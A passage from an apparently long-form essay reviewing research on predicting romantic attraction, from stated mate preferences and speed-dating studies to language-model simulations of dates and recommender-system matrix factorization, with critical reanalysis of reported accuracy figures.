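| | Men: stated | Men: revealed | Women: stated | Women: revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks | 15 | 9 | 23 | 10 |
| Earning potential | 26 | 22 | 19 | 23 |

Heterosexual men rated looks as more desirable than heterosexual women did, and women rated earning potential as more desirable than men did. Neither difference appeared in their revealed preferences, measured by how strongly each trait predicted their feelings about a partner. For looks, the figures were 0.46 for men and 0.45 for women. For earning potential, they were 0.27 and 0.28. Both sexes underestimated how much looks mattered to them, women more so than men. Women overestimated how much earning potential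 mattered to them, while men underestimated it.

These revealed preferences could partly reflect existing feelings, since people in love may find their partners sexier because they love them. But Eastwick and Finkel cite a meta-analysis that pooled 97 studies and also found no sex difference, and some of those studies used representative samples and people's actual incomes. Li and colleagues, however, found large sex differences when people met potential partners who ranged from unattractive to moderately attractive, or who had low-status jobs. Eastwick and Finkel reply that the partners in the attractiveness experiment were drawn from only eight people, two for each condition, so the result may reflect the quirks of those eight. The larger body of evidence supports Eastwick and Finkel.

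A dating service that took these answers literally would show women too many high earners and too few attractive men. It could correct for this by giving looks more weight than they ask for, but the correction would be the same for every woman.

### Who described the partners, and when people stated their ideals

Participants in the 43-country study described their partners themselves, as in 30 of the 35 earlier studies. This could make matching look more important than it is, because people who are happy with a partner may come to see that partner as having the qualities they value. There is experimental evidence for this. PsyPost's *Scientists rewired people's romantic type using a made-up trait* reports that when Ariana da Silva Frost and Paul Eastwick changed people's ideals, the new ideals could lead them to see their current partners more favorably. One of the six statements about feelings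 in the 43-country study was also that the person "is very much my ideal romantic partner", which may have prompted people to think of the ideals they had just rated.

To check whether flattering perceptions of partners explained the effect, the researchers used the partner's level of education, which is harder to view too favorably. The effect was 0.03 both for single people and for those in relationships, close to the 0.04 average for the other traits. Flattering perceptions therefore don't seem to explain the whole effect, but one trait is weak evidence when the effects are this small.

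Eastwick and colleagues suggest that if partners described themselves instead, the corrected effect might fall from 0.19 to about 0.10, or 1% of the variance. Some of that fall could come from partners describing themselves inaccurately. Ana responds to Dev as she sees him, so her own ratings may be the better guide to why she likes him. But before they meet, a service has only what Dev says about himself, so the lower figure is more relevant to matchmaking.

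Most participants stated their ideals and described their partner in the same sitting, which could also inflate the effect, because people may adjust their ideals to fit the partner they have. A delay between the two reduces this problem, but it can make a real effect look weaker, since people's answers vary from one occasion to the next. The researchers therefore questioned a separate sample of 1,585 Americans twice, about three and a half months apart.

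| Relationship status | People | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner both times | 709 | 0.24 |
| Single at first, with a new partner later | 189 | 0.24 |
| Single both times | 687 | 0.01 |

The people with new partners had stated their ideals before the relationship began, so they couldn't have adjusted those ideals to fit it. This is good evidence that ideals stated in advance have some value, though with 189 people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.38. However, people described their new partners only after getting together, when their ideals may already have influenced how they saw those partners.

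The result for people who stayed single is harder to explain. In the main survey, single people's ideals predicted their feelings about the person they most desired, but here the effect disappeared. The researchers suggest that rejections may have changed what these people wanted, or that single people see someone they desire as fitting their ideals only when they have just been thinking about those ideals. Either explanation would be a problem for a dating service, which typically uses a form someone filled in earlier to predict their feelings about a person they are not yet with.

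### Whether a stranger's list works as well

*Negligible evidence that people desire partners who uniquely fit their ideals* (Sparks, Daly and colleagues, 2020) tested people's self-knowledge more directly. Participants named the three qualities that mattered most to them, then rated how much particular people had those qualities and how much they desired those people. They also rated the same people on three qualities that another participant had named. They judged blind dates in one study, and friends, acquaintances and romantic partners in the other. According to UC Davis' *Do We Know What We Want in a Romantic Partner?*, more than 700 people took part.

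Participants felt more desire for people who had the qualities on their own list. But the qualities on the stranger's list predicted their desire equally well. This might have been because the two lists often named the same things, so the researchers sorted all 1,011 qualities into 95 categories and tried three ways of removing overlaps, but the result didn't change.

Eastwick, one of the researchers, compared this to a restaurant where "you might as well let a random stranger order for you". The 43-country study he later led suggests the comparison is slightly exaggerated. The three qualities a person values most are probably ones almost everyone wants, and stated ideals were least predictive for those traits. The earlier study also had only about 700 people, so it could easily have missed a small advantage for a person's own list. A list of 35 traits contains some personal information,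 but probably too little for people to notice.

### The case that ideals guide choice

Other researchers have long argued that ideals matter. Garth Fletcher, Jeffry Simpson and colleagues developed the ideal standards model, in which people judge a relationship partly by how far their partner falls short of their ideals. Campbell, Simpson and colleagues (2001) argue that these gaps also help people explain problems and conflicts in the relationship. The 43-country study partly supports this view. Eastwick and Finkel had replied that ideals don't predict how people feel about someone they aren't dating, but the new data from single participants contradicted that claim.

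Some of the older evidence for the model is weaker than it looks. Fletcher and colleagues asked people directly how well potential partners met their standards, such as their standard for attractiveness, and found that people strongly preferred those who met them. But in another study, answers to this kind of question correlated at about 0.90 with ratings of how attractive the person was. People seem to answer by rating the person, so their ideals may not affect their answers.

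The evolutionary psychologists Daniel Conroy-Beam and David Buss look at whom people end up with. Such evidence includes the correlation between people's ideals and their partners' traits, and the overall distance between the two. Measuring overall distance allows for trade-offs, since a partner can fall short on one trait and still be closer to the ideal than anyone else available. *How Are Mate Preferences Linked with Actual Mate Selection?* applies this approach to 107 newlywed couples. It averages ratings of each person from that person, their spouse and two interviewers, which reduces the effect of a spouse's flattering view.

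Overall distance predicted feelings fairly well in the 43-country study (β = −0.31), but it has the same flaw as the uncorrected pattern metric, because an unkind partner is far from nearly everyone's ideal. *Best Practices for Testing the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference-Matching* (Eastwick, Finkel and Simpson, 2019) also argues that a correlation between ideals and partners' traits doesn't test whether a match improves how people feel. The correlation could arise because people change their ideals after choosing a partner, or because they mostly meet people who share their values, as Democrats and Republicans do.

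Following people for longer helps to separate these explanations. In *Probing the predictive validity of ideal partner preferences for future partner traits* (2023), Driebe, Stern, Gerlach and colleagues returned to participants 13 years after they had stated their ideals while single. Their partners' traits matched their current ideals more closely than their original ones, which suggests that some participants had adjusted their ideals. A closer match was associated with greater commitment on every measure, but not with better relationship quality on the corrected pattern metric. It was also only weakly related to who started a break-up.

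Still, studies of couples may understate the influence of ideals. If Ana never dates unambitious men, all her partners will be fairly ambitious, and this range restriction could hide how strongly her ideals influence whom she considers. To detect that influence, researchers need to include the people she would normally rule out.

Ledgerwood and Eastwick (2019) describe an experiment in which participants stated their ideals at one session, then at a later session read a profile that the researchers had written either to match those ideals or to clash with them. Participants were more interested in the person when the profile matched. They then met that person, who was working with the researchers and followed a script. After the conversation, participants whose ideals were matched were no longer more interested than the others. The experiment had only about 100 participants, so it may have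 missed a small remaining difference. But if the pattern holds, a dating app could use stated ideals to predict very well whose profiles its customers will choose, yet learn little from them about whom those customers will like in person.

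## What can be predicted once two people have met

A service that waits until after a first date can consider how the two people felt about each other when they met, information that no form contains. Those feelings help predict what happens next only if they last.

### Whether first impressions last

Baxter and colleagues tested this with three speed-dating studies. Two were the Northwestern studies in which questionnaires had failed to predict who would especially like whom, and the third took place at an anime convention in Toronto in 2015. More than 550 people went on over 6,600 dates, counting each date once per person. The researchers split the desire people reported right after each date into actor, partner and relationship effects. Pairs who both said yes could contact each other, and they answered repeated surveys over the next one to four months.

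The table below converts the published odds ratios to percentages, which are easier to understand. It starts from a hypothetical 30% chance of each outcome for an average matched pair and shows how that chance changes when one of the three effects is one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | Partner effect (popularity) | Relationship effect (personal liking) | Actor effect (generosity) |
|---|---|---|---|
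| Sending the first message | 45% | 40% | 31% |
| Being in touch or meeting up | 33% | 38% | 26% |
| Still being romantically interested | 51% | 43% | 33% |

Averaged over all the outcomes, partner effects (popularity) correlated at 0.22 with what happened later and relationship effects (personal liking) at 0.15, explaining about 5% and 2% of the variance. Popularity better predicted whom people wrote to and whom they still found attractive, but personal liking was the better predictor of whether a pair stayed in touch or met up, although the ranges of plausible values overlap slightly.

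Personal liking predicted romantic interest weeks later, so relationship effects must be more than noise or a passing mood. The first messages are weaker evidence because people nearly always sent them within a few days, when the same mood or the memory of having said yes could still have influenced them.

The correlations probably understate how well a first impression predicts later interest. Only pairs in which both people said yes received the surveys, so the study has no later reports on the dates that went badly. This is range restriction again, because people who chose each other vary less in initial desire than everyone who met.

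The odds that Dev and Ana were in touch later were 47% higher for each standard deviation of his special liking for her, about the same as the effect of her special liking for him. Being liked by someone who liked everybody lowered the odds, as people rated such matches as less physically attractive. But people had only a faint idea of who especially liked them. A match's special liking for them predicted how attracted they thought that match was, but the standardized effect was only 0.08, or less than 1% of the variance. Their own general popularity was a better predictor, at 0.19.

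### Reading and watching other people's dates

An outside observer might notice signs of attraction that the daters miss. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, the transcripts of 964 speed dates from the 2007 Northwestern group. The transcripts averaged 864 words. The model rated from 1 to 9 how likely each pair was to exchange contact details, and the researchers averaged three attempts. Four people read 500 of the same transcripts, and eighteen others watched videos of the dates. Of the pairs, 23% matched.

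| Observer | Correlation with matching | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reading transcripts | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| People reading transcripts | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| People watching videos | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The AUCs follow from the correlations if the ratings follow bell curves.

Part of the gap between readers and viewers arises because the viewers' ratings were averaged over many judges and the readers' over only four, which leaves more noise in the readers' average. The reliability of the averaged ratings was 0.92 for the viewers and 0.46 for the readers. Dividing each correlation by the square root of its reliability corrects for this, and raises the readers' correlation to about 0.19 and the viewers' to 0.32. The viewers still did much better, so the video must have contained useful information that the words did not.

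That information may have little to do with personal fit. Viewers could see how attractive both people were, and two popular people are more likely to match than two unpopular ones. Matz and colleagues did not subtract popularity and generosity from the outcome, so a viewer who judged only looks could have scored fairly well. GPT-4 could likewise have been detecting people who are charming with everyone. To find out whether observers can detect that Ana especially likes Dev, researchers would have to correlate the observers' ratings with the relationship effects.

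Adding GPT-4's ratings to the daters' own stated intentions slightly improved predictions of who would match (p = 0.03), while adding human readers' ratings did not. Matz and colleagues take this as a sign that the model detected cues the readers had missed. However, the estimate for the readers came from about half as many dates and was so imprecise that the two results don't differ significantly. The readers were also better than GPT-4 at predicting how the daters rated the experience, with an average correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.13 to 0.23 for the model.

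### Cues that seem romantic but aren't

To see what the judgments were based on, the researchers counted words in 117 categories and correlated the counts with GPT-4's predictions, the human judges' predictions and the actual matches.

| Feature of the conversation | Correlation with GPT-4's prediction | With human judges' prediction | With actual matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone ("good", "new") | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
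| Overall emotional tone | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Certainty ("really", "of course") | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Negations ("not", "never") | −0.29 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Common verbs ("is", "have") | −0.15 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Positive emotion ("love", "happy") | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Number of words | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

GPT-4 predicted more matches after cheerful, confident conversations, but tone and certainty were almost unrelated to whether pairs matched. It predicted fewer matches when pairs used "not" and "never" more, although those pairs were slightly more likely to match. People made many of the same mistakes. Neither took account of talk about money, which was one of the strongest signs that a pair would not match. With 117 categories, about six would appear to predict matching by chance, so the weaker associations need to be tested again in other data.

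The number of words spoken in four minutes had a correlation of 0.13 with matching (last row of the table), so a program that only counted words would have predicted matches as well as GPT-4 or the people who read the transcripts.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 to explain its predictions and to rate each date on thirteen qualities drawn from those explanations. Ten of the ratings were related to whether the pair actually matched, most strongly humour and flirtation. Smoothness and moments of tension influenced GPT-4's predictions but were not related to the outcome. A regression on all thirteen ratings explained roughly 3% of the variance in matching, about twice as much as GPT-4's direct predictions. Those predictions seem to have used some relevant qualities but weighted them badly, which researchers with data on real outcomes can partly correct.

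This version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, and later models are far more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3, from early 2024, gave similar results in the same study but is also out of date. A current model might do better with the transcripts, and one that can process sound and video might equal the human viewers. The human readers' low score suggests that the transcripts leave out much of what matters, but four readers are too few to establish the highest accuracy possible from transcripts alone.

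### Dates between simulated people

Dating services want predictions before the date, when there is no conversation to analyze, so some researchers have language models simulate the date first. Shang, Yan and Liu (2025), in *Love First, Know Later*, used records of speed dates held at Columbia University between 2002 and 2004, which contain 8,378 ratings by about 550 people. One language model turned each person's questionnaire answers into a character description of 300 to 500 words. A second played both characters in a conversation, writing their private thoughts as well as their spoken replies. A third acted as an observer and rated the pair's compatibility from 0 to 10.

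A reasonable argument for this approach is that the speed-dating studies were too small to reveal thousands of weak effects of compatible traits, but a language model doesn't have to learn them from a thousand dates. It has already been trained on a great deal of writing about how people get along, and a simulated conversation may apply that knowledge to two particular people.

A simulation can't add missing facts. Its only facts about Ana and Dev come from their answers, and the rest is general knowledge about people or invention. If Dev resembles someone Ana once loved but that isn't on the forms, simulating more dinners won't reveal it.

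On the data available before the dates, the observer's ratings had an AUC of 0.60, and logistic regression on the questionnaire answers had an AUC of 0.61. Combining the observer's rating with those of the two simulated daters lowered the AUC to 0.57. The observer also read both character descriptions, so the conversation may not have contributed even to the 0.60. Testing an observer who saw only the descriptions would show whether the simulated date helped.

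Shang and colleagues nevertheless report that their method beat the alternatives, because on another measure, F1, it scored 0.67 against 0.66. F1 combines the share of predicted matches that are real (precision) with the share of real matches that the predictor finds (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "match" has perfect recall, and its precision is the share of pairs that match. If that share is p, the program's F1 is 2p / (1 + p). With an AUC as low as 0.60, an F1 of 0.67 is possible only if about half of the test cases were matches. But if p is 0.5, always answering "match" also scores 0.67, so the simulated dates did no better on F1 than a program with no information about anyone.

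The scores in a second test looked much more impressive, but the test involved no forecast because the couples were already married or divorced when they answered the survey. Using 54 questions answered by 170 couples, the observer separated married from divorced couples with an AUC of 0.92, and logistic regression did so almost perfectly. The questions were about trust and conflict in the marriage, so the results show that divorced people describe their marriages differently.

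### What the convergence theorem assumes

Shang and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee that better simulations will lead to better matches. They make two assumptions about relationships. One is that a few critical moments, such as a conflict over careers, determine the outcome. The other is that people behave consistently in those moments. Let R* be a pair's true compatibility score and R̂ the score from the simulation. The theorem states that

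|R̂ − R*| ≤ L₁ε + L₂δ

Here ε is the largest difference between how likely a real person is to do something and how likely the simulated person is to do it. The other error term, δ, measures how unpredictable people are in critical moments, and L₁ and L₂ are constants. The error in the score shrinks to zero as ε and δ do.

The proof has three main steps. If simulated people behave almost like the real ones, the simulated conversation will be close to the real one. If two conversations are close, the observer will give them similar ratings. And if every pair's score is close enough to its true value, everyone's order of preference among possible partners will be correct, so the program will arrive at the same stable matching. (A matching is stable if no two people would both rather be with each other than with the partners assigned to them.)

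The theorem depends on defining R*, the "true" score, as the rating the observer would give after seeing the real interaction. It shows that a perfect simulation would lead the observer to the same opinion as the real date would, but not that this opinion is right. Matz and colleagues came close to testing whether it is right when they gave GPT-4 the words of real dates, which by the theorem's standard contain no simulation error. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.12 with matching.

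The bound also covers only mistakes about how Ana and Dev behave, not mistakes about what happens to them, such as the waiter spilling the wine. Making ε small requires an accurate model of how one particular person would act in every important situation, which is at least as hard as the original problem.

A smaller gap is that the proof relies on there being only one stable matching. This holds if both members of a pair share a single score, but a shared score ignores one-sided attraction. If they feel differently about each other, there may be more than one stable matching. Suppose Ana prefers Dev and Bea prefers Emil, while Dev prefers Bea and Emil prefers Ana. Giving both women their first choice is stable, and so is giving both men theirs.

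### How to read an accuracy of 77.8%

In *CogniPair*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a much higher accuracy, 77.8%, from the same Columbia records. They built 551 digital twins with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and gave each twin separate components for emotion, memory, planning, social norms and goals. After a simulated conversation of eight turns, each twin decided whether it wanted to meet the other again.

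That figure depends on which surveys the twins' preferences came from. The Columbia participants filled in one survey when they signed up and others after the event.

| Preferences used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First survey only | 58.9% |
| First and second | 69.4% |
| All surveys | 77.8% |

Ye and colleagues don't specify whether the later preferences were the participants' recorded answers or the twins' simulated ones. If they were recorded answers, the 77.8% relies on information from after the dates and isn't a forecast. In the follow-up *Cognibit* paper, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) state that the figure rests on profiles from before the dates. In that case, nearly 19 points of accuracy would have come from simulated changes of preference, which contain no new facts about the participants. They also report that ordinary logistic regression came close to 77.8% without any simulation,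 reaching 75.3% when it used the ratings people gave after their dates.

The baseline is also unclear because it depends on what counts as a match. In the Columbia records, people said yes to about 42% of their dates, but both people said yes on only about one date in six. If the task was to predict one person's decision, always answering "no" would be right 58% of the time, about one point below the 58.9% from the first survey. If the task was to predict mutual matches, always answering "no match" would be right about 84% of the time, more often than the full system.

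The comparison table in *Cognibit* suggests that the methods were predicting single decisions rather than matches. One weak method has an accuracy of 42% and an F1 of 0.589, almost exactly what a program would score by always answering "yes" if 42% of the outcomes were positive. But *CogniPair* describes its result as match prediction, and an accuracy without its baseline isn't enough to show which was predicted. For prediction before a meeting, 58.9% is the safer figure.

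Ye and colleagues also showed 20 people recordings of their own twins on simulated dates, and the participants agreed with 74% of the twins' choices. This is weaker evidence than a correct prediction, because the participants saw each choice before giving their opinion. The choice-blindness experiments showed that people can readily explain a preference they never expressed.

The example in *CogniPair* shows how a simulation can invent compatibility. Emma's profile mentions marketing, outdoor activities and travel, and Michael's mentions software, music, cooking and technology. In their simulated conversation, the twins discover a shared fascination with Japan, and Michael's twin says a documentary about Japanese food inspired him to make ramen. Neither profile mentions Japan or the documentary. The final report rates the pair 87% compatible, lists Japan among their points of connection,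 and suggests that Emma ask Michael about the documentary.

Later tests by the same team give little evidence that the twins' elaborate design helps. In *Cognibit*, three language-model judges could not distinguish conversations by twins with the emotional and cognitive components from those by a simple rule-based program. The revised paper withdraws an earlier result that had favoured the combined design, because the scores attributed to a language model had come from a program that counted length and keywords. In another test, using simulated conversations to choose partners raised the quality of recommendations from 2.82 to 3.08 out of 5, but the judge was again a language model and the profiles had been written for training chatbots. GPT-4's mistakes about real dates show that a language model's rating of a couple can differ from what attracts the people involved.

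### Couples who are already together

Couples have had far more than four minutes to learn about each other, and researchers can ask them about the relationship itself. In 2020, Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and dozens of colleagues pooled 43 studies that had followed a total of 11,196 couples. They used random forests to predict relationship quality, such as how satisfied or committed people were, from people's answers about themselves and their relationships. The personal questions included depression, general satisfaction with life and insecurity in close relationships. The relationship questions included how committed the partner seemed, how appreciated the person felt, and how much the couple fought.

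| Information used | Variance explained at the start | Variance explained at the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the relationship | up to 45% | up to 18% |
| Personal traits and well-being | up to 21% | up to 12% |

These figures are far higher than anything in the speed-dating studies, but the task is much easier. Someone who says that their partner is committed and appreciative has almost said that the relationship is good. Reports of chemistry had the same problem when they predicted desire after a speed date. By the end of the studies, the advantage of the relationship questions had shrunk considerably.

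People's own answers explained two to four times as much variance as their partners' answers. Once a model had a person's own views of the relationship, adding that person's traits, the partner's traits or the partner's views did not improve its predictions. The team suggests that traits matter through the experiences they create. If Dev's bad temper makes Ana unhappy, her report of frequent fights already contains the relevant information, so his temper score adds nothing.

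Like the speed-dating studies, this result is evidence against strong effects of compatible traits, but it can't rule out a large number of weak ones. The pooled sample is large, but each random forest was trained on a single study, and the studies averaged only about 260 couples.

Changes in relationship quality were largely unpredictable from any combination of answers. Noise explains part of this, because a change score contains the errors of two measurements. If both measurements have the same reliability and their correlation with each other is r, then

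reliability of the change = (reliability − r) / (1 − r)

If, hypothetically, a measure of couples' happiness had a reliability of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.70 over time, the measured change would have a reliability of 0.67. A perfect predictor could then explain two thirds of the variance in change, so measurement error alone would not make change unpredictable. Change is probably hard to predict because it depends on events that had not yet happened, such as a lost job or a new baby, and on influences that the questionnaires didn't cover. A model can therefore identify which couples are happy now much better than it can predict which will become happier or less happy.

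### Own traits, partner's traits and similarity

Großmann, Hottung and Krohn-Grimberghe (2019), in *Machine learning meets partner matching*, looked more closely at whose traits matter. They used personality questionnaires from German couples to predict how 192 people would describe their relationships four years later, by which time 55 had separated. The questionnaires had about 1,000 items, and adding scale scores and several measures of similarity brought the total to 4,904 variables, far more than the number of people.

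The researchers used elastic net regression to avoid fitting chance patterns. This method reduces the weight of every variable and sets many weights to zero. They trained the model on nine tenths of the people, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with different divisions of the sample. They always kept both members of a couple in the same part, so the model could not be trained on one partner's happiness and tested on the other's.

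| Information used | Published variance explained | Reduction in squared error compared with guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Person's own answers | 33% | 40% |
| Partner's answers | 7% | 18% |
| Both | 37% | 45% |
| Both, plus similarity | 37% | 45% |
| Relationship-related personality only | 38% | 46% |
| General personality only | 1% | 12% |
| Values only | −11% | 4% |
| Interests only | −11% | 1% |

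The two columns use different baselines. The published figures compare the model with the average of each test group, which nobody could know in advance and which varies a lot by chance because each group has only about 19 people. The second column is the fairer guide to what the model achieved because it compares the model with the average of the training data, which a real predictor could use. Guessing that average scores −12% on the published measure.

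By either measure, people's own answers mattered most. Adding the partner's answers produced a small gain that was not statistically significant, and adding similarity produced none. A study of 192 people could easily miss small effects. But Großmann and colleagues also cite large national samples from Australia, Britain and Germany, in which people's own broad personality traits explained about 6% of the variance in satisfaction, their partner's traits explained 1% to 3%, and similarity between the two explained less than 0.5%.

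This ordering is discouraging for matchmakers. To recommend someone for Ana in particular, they would have to use similarity or some other combination of both people's traits, but shared values and interests, which dating profiles often emphasize, were among the least useful information in the study.

The 33% for people's own answers is also less of a forecast than it seems, because couples had typically been together for more than three years when they filled in the questionnaires. Nearly all the predictive power came from questions about love, conflict and past experiences in relationships. These questions did not name the current partner, but someone in an unhappy relationship may well give gloomier answers about relationships in general. In 27 cases, one partner's personality was measured only in the later survey, along with the outcome. Großmann and colleagues acknowledge that the partners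 had already influenced each other and that the model needs testing on people who answer before they meet.

### Whether attraction arises in the meeting or is revealed by it

There are two main explanations for why so much more can be predicted after two people meet than before. One is that the conversation itself creates attraction. Ana makes a joke, Dev laughs, she relaxes, and each response affects the next. On another evening Dev might not have laughed, and no attraction would have developed. The other explanation is that the meeting reveals lasting qualities that no questionnaire recorded, such as Dev's face, voice and way of listening, and that Ana would have responded to them on any evening. Better data from before the meeting could predict the result if the second explanation is right, but not if the first is.

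The relationship effects in the speed-dating studies probably include some steady personal taste that the questionnaires did not measure. The women in the Vienna study had steady personal tastes in men's faces, although they saw only photographs, and people on a speed date see each other's faces too. The speed-dating questionnaires asked people how attractive they thought they were, and the answers contain no information about what their faces look like.

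Much of the other evidence fits both explanations. Baxter and colleagues found that special liking lasts, but a lucky first conversation can also have lasting effects. If Ana writes to Dev because of one good joke, they may meet again and come to like each other for other reasons. Relationship effects also seem to grow as people get better acquainted, perhaps because they build a shared history or because they discover more of each other's qualities.

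The transcript results are evidence against the simplest version of the first explanation. If attraction came mostly from what two people said to each other, readers should have detected it, but their ratings correlated only 0.13 with matching. The better results from video don't show which explanation is right, because video captures both lasting features, such as faces, and behavior specific to that date, such as glances and laughter.

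Even a person's behaviour during a conversation may not be specific to that conversation. Matz and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked attraction to asking follow-up questions and to using a similar style of speech. Dev may ask Ana many questions because she fascinates him, or because he asks everyone many questions. Researchers could separate these explanations by applying the social relations model to the behaviour as well as to the ratings. If most of his questioning were an actor effect, they could detect it in his conversations with other people before he met Ana.

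The questionnaires left out much of what people notice within seconds, so their failure is only weak evidence that attraction is created on the spot. A better test would have Ana watch videos of Dev, Emil and Finn talking to other women, rate all three men, then meet them and rate them again. Other women would do the same, so that researchers could remove each man's general popularity from both sets of ratings. If Ana's particular liking for Dev on video predicted her particular liking for him in person, that preference would have existed before they met. If it didn't, and she rated the videos consistently when she watched them again, her liking for him in person would more likely depend on how the two of them behaved together.

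## Learning a person's taste from that person's past choices

If Ana's special liking for Dev comes from a taste she had before they met, that taste probably influenced whom she liked in the past too. A record of her past choices could reveal it even if she has never noticed it and no questionnaire asks about it. Streaming services and online shops ask customers few questions and instead predict what they will like from what they have watched, bought or rated.

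### Adding a personal term to popularity

The standard method is the latent-factor model, also known as matrix factorization. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, write its prediction as

predicted rating = mean + user bias + item bias + (user vector · item vector)

The first three terms match the social relations model, with the user bias as the actor effect and the item bias as the partner effect. In the paper's example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars above average, and Joe rates films 0.3 stars lower than most people do. His predicted rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.9 stars, and it would be the same if he hated romances.

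The last term predicts the relationship effect. Each vector is a short list of numbers, one for each dimension on which films differ. A film's numbers describe where it lies on each dimension, and a person's numbers describe how much that person likes films that are high on it. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives the last term.

In this invented example, the first factor runs from escapist (negative) to serious (positive) and the second from mainstream to quirky. The mean rating is again 3.7. Ana has a bias of −0.2 and the vector (0.5, 0.5), while Bea has a bias of +0.2 and the vector (−0.5, 0).

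| | Slow family drama | Superhero film |
|---|---|---|
| Item vector | (1.0, 0.8) | (−0.8, −1.0) |
| Item bias | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Ana: mean and biases | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Ana: personal term | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| **Ana: prediction** | **4.3** | **2.9** |
| Bea: mean and biases | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Bea: personal term | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| **Bea: prediction** | **3.3** | **4.6** |

Ana's personal term for the drama is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The biases alone rank the superhero film first for both women, but adding the personal term reverses the order for Ana.

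The program learns the factors and each film's position on them from the ratings alone. It starts with arbitrary vectors and goes through the known ratings, slightly adjusting the person's vector and the film's vector whenever a prediction is wrong. If Ana gives the drama a 5, the error is 0.7. With a step size of 0.1, each of her numbers changes by 0.1 × 0.7 × the film's number, so her vector moves from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.57, 0.56). After many passes, films that appeal to the same people have similar vectors. In Netflix's data, the first factor had lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end and serious films with strong female leads at the other. The second separated quirky independent films from formulaic mainstream ones.

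Such a model can also fit noise. Two factors are enough to reproduce all nine relationship effects in the invented speed-dating table. (One solution uses the vectors (1, 0) for Ana, (0, 1) for Bea, (−1, −1) for Cora, (1, −1) for Dev, (−1, 0) for Emil and (0, 1) for Finn.) But the effects disappeared when the women met the men again, so these vectors would not have helped predict the results of the second meetings. To limit this, programs penalize large numbers in the vectors, which keeps a vector close to zero unless many ratings support it. Someone whose vector is zero gets predictions based on the biases alone.

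### How much of the Netflix Prize came from personal taste

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to the first team whose predictions had a typical error at least 10% below that of its own system. It released more than 100 million ratings from 480,189 customers on 17,770 films. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009), by one of the winners, reports how accurately his team's biases predicted ratings without any personal term. The errors for simple averages come from lecture slides by Althoff (2021), and the last column is calculated from the errors.

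| Predictor | Typical error in stars | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ratings | 1.1296 | 0% |
| Each customer's average | 1.0651 | 11.1% |
| Each film's average | 1.0533 | 13.1% |
| Customer and film biases that change over time | 0.9555 | 28.4% |
| Netflix's own system | 0.9514 | 29.1% |
| The same biases, adjusted for how many films the customer rated that day | 0.9278 | 32.5% |
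| Prize target | 0.8563 | 42.5% |

The biases therefore accounted for between two thirds and three quarters of the accuracy needed to win, and personal terms for the rest. With the adjustment for daily activity, biases alone were more accurate than the system Netflix was using.

That adjustment shows why the exact share is uncertain. Koren suggests that people who rate many films in one sitting mostly remember old favourites and films they hated, so their choice of films to rate reflects their taste. Most of the improvement disappeared once the model included personal terms, so either part of the model could account for it.

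The personal share of the variance also matters more than its size suggests. A customer's own bias, like any actor effect, can't help choose a film, but the film averages can. Those averages explained 13% of the variance, about the same as the further 14% explained by adding personal terms to the time-varying biases. More than half of the variance remained unexplained, and the noise behind the "magic barrier" accounts for only part of it.

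### Personalization against popularity in recent systems

Predicting ratings is only a proxy for recommending well. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) modelled the viewing of two million Netflix users and simulated replacing the recommendations they saw. In the simulation, showing everyone the same popular titles made users 12% less likely to watch anything on a given day. A basic latent-factor model reduced that likelihood by 4%, and random titles reduced it by 16%.

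By these figures, a popularity list provides a quarter of what the current system gains over random suggestions, and personalization provides the other three quarters. The personal share is much larger than in the Netflix Prize, probably because people can find the biggest hits without help. The figures come from simulations, mostly by Netflix employees, but the researchers checked their model against an experiment that randomly changed which kinds of titles people saw. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they actually watched.

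Some recommendation systems that look personalized capture little of an individual's taste. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, tested a system in which one language model summarizes a customer's past reviews as a written profile and a second model predicts ratings from that profile. It did about as well as the best conventional methods at ranking films that customers had already chosen and reviewed. For each of 200 customers, the researchers then mixed one film the customer had liked with 99 films the customer had no recorded contact with. On average, a latent-factor model trained to rank films placed the liked film at the 81st percentile, a popularity list placed it at the 70th, and the profile system placed it between the 51st and 54th. Chance would place it at the 50th.

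The system had mostly learned from the profiles how generously each customer rates. Only 4% to 16% of the variance in its predictions came from particular combinations of profile and film. When the researchers changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime thrillers, the predicted ratings of romance, action and crime films all rose by similar amounts. Training on ratings seems to be the cause, because a latent-factor model trained on them reached only the 55th percentile. People rate films they have chosen to watch, so their ratings contain little information about the films they would never choose.

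### How far to trust one person's record

Suppose Ana has rated a few slow films, and her ratings are higher than expected after the biases are subtracted. She may love slow films, or she may just have seen a few that suited her. A program must estimate how much of the difference to attribute to her taste.

Let her true liking for slow films be a, which varies between people around an average of zero with variance B. Each of her n ratings equals a plus independent noise with variance N, and x is the average of those ratings. If the program predicts w × x, its expected squared error is

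(1 − w)² × B + w² × N/n

The first part is the cost of ignoring real taste, and the second is the cost of trusting noise. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = B / (B + N/n) = n / (n + k), where k = N/B

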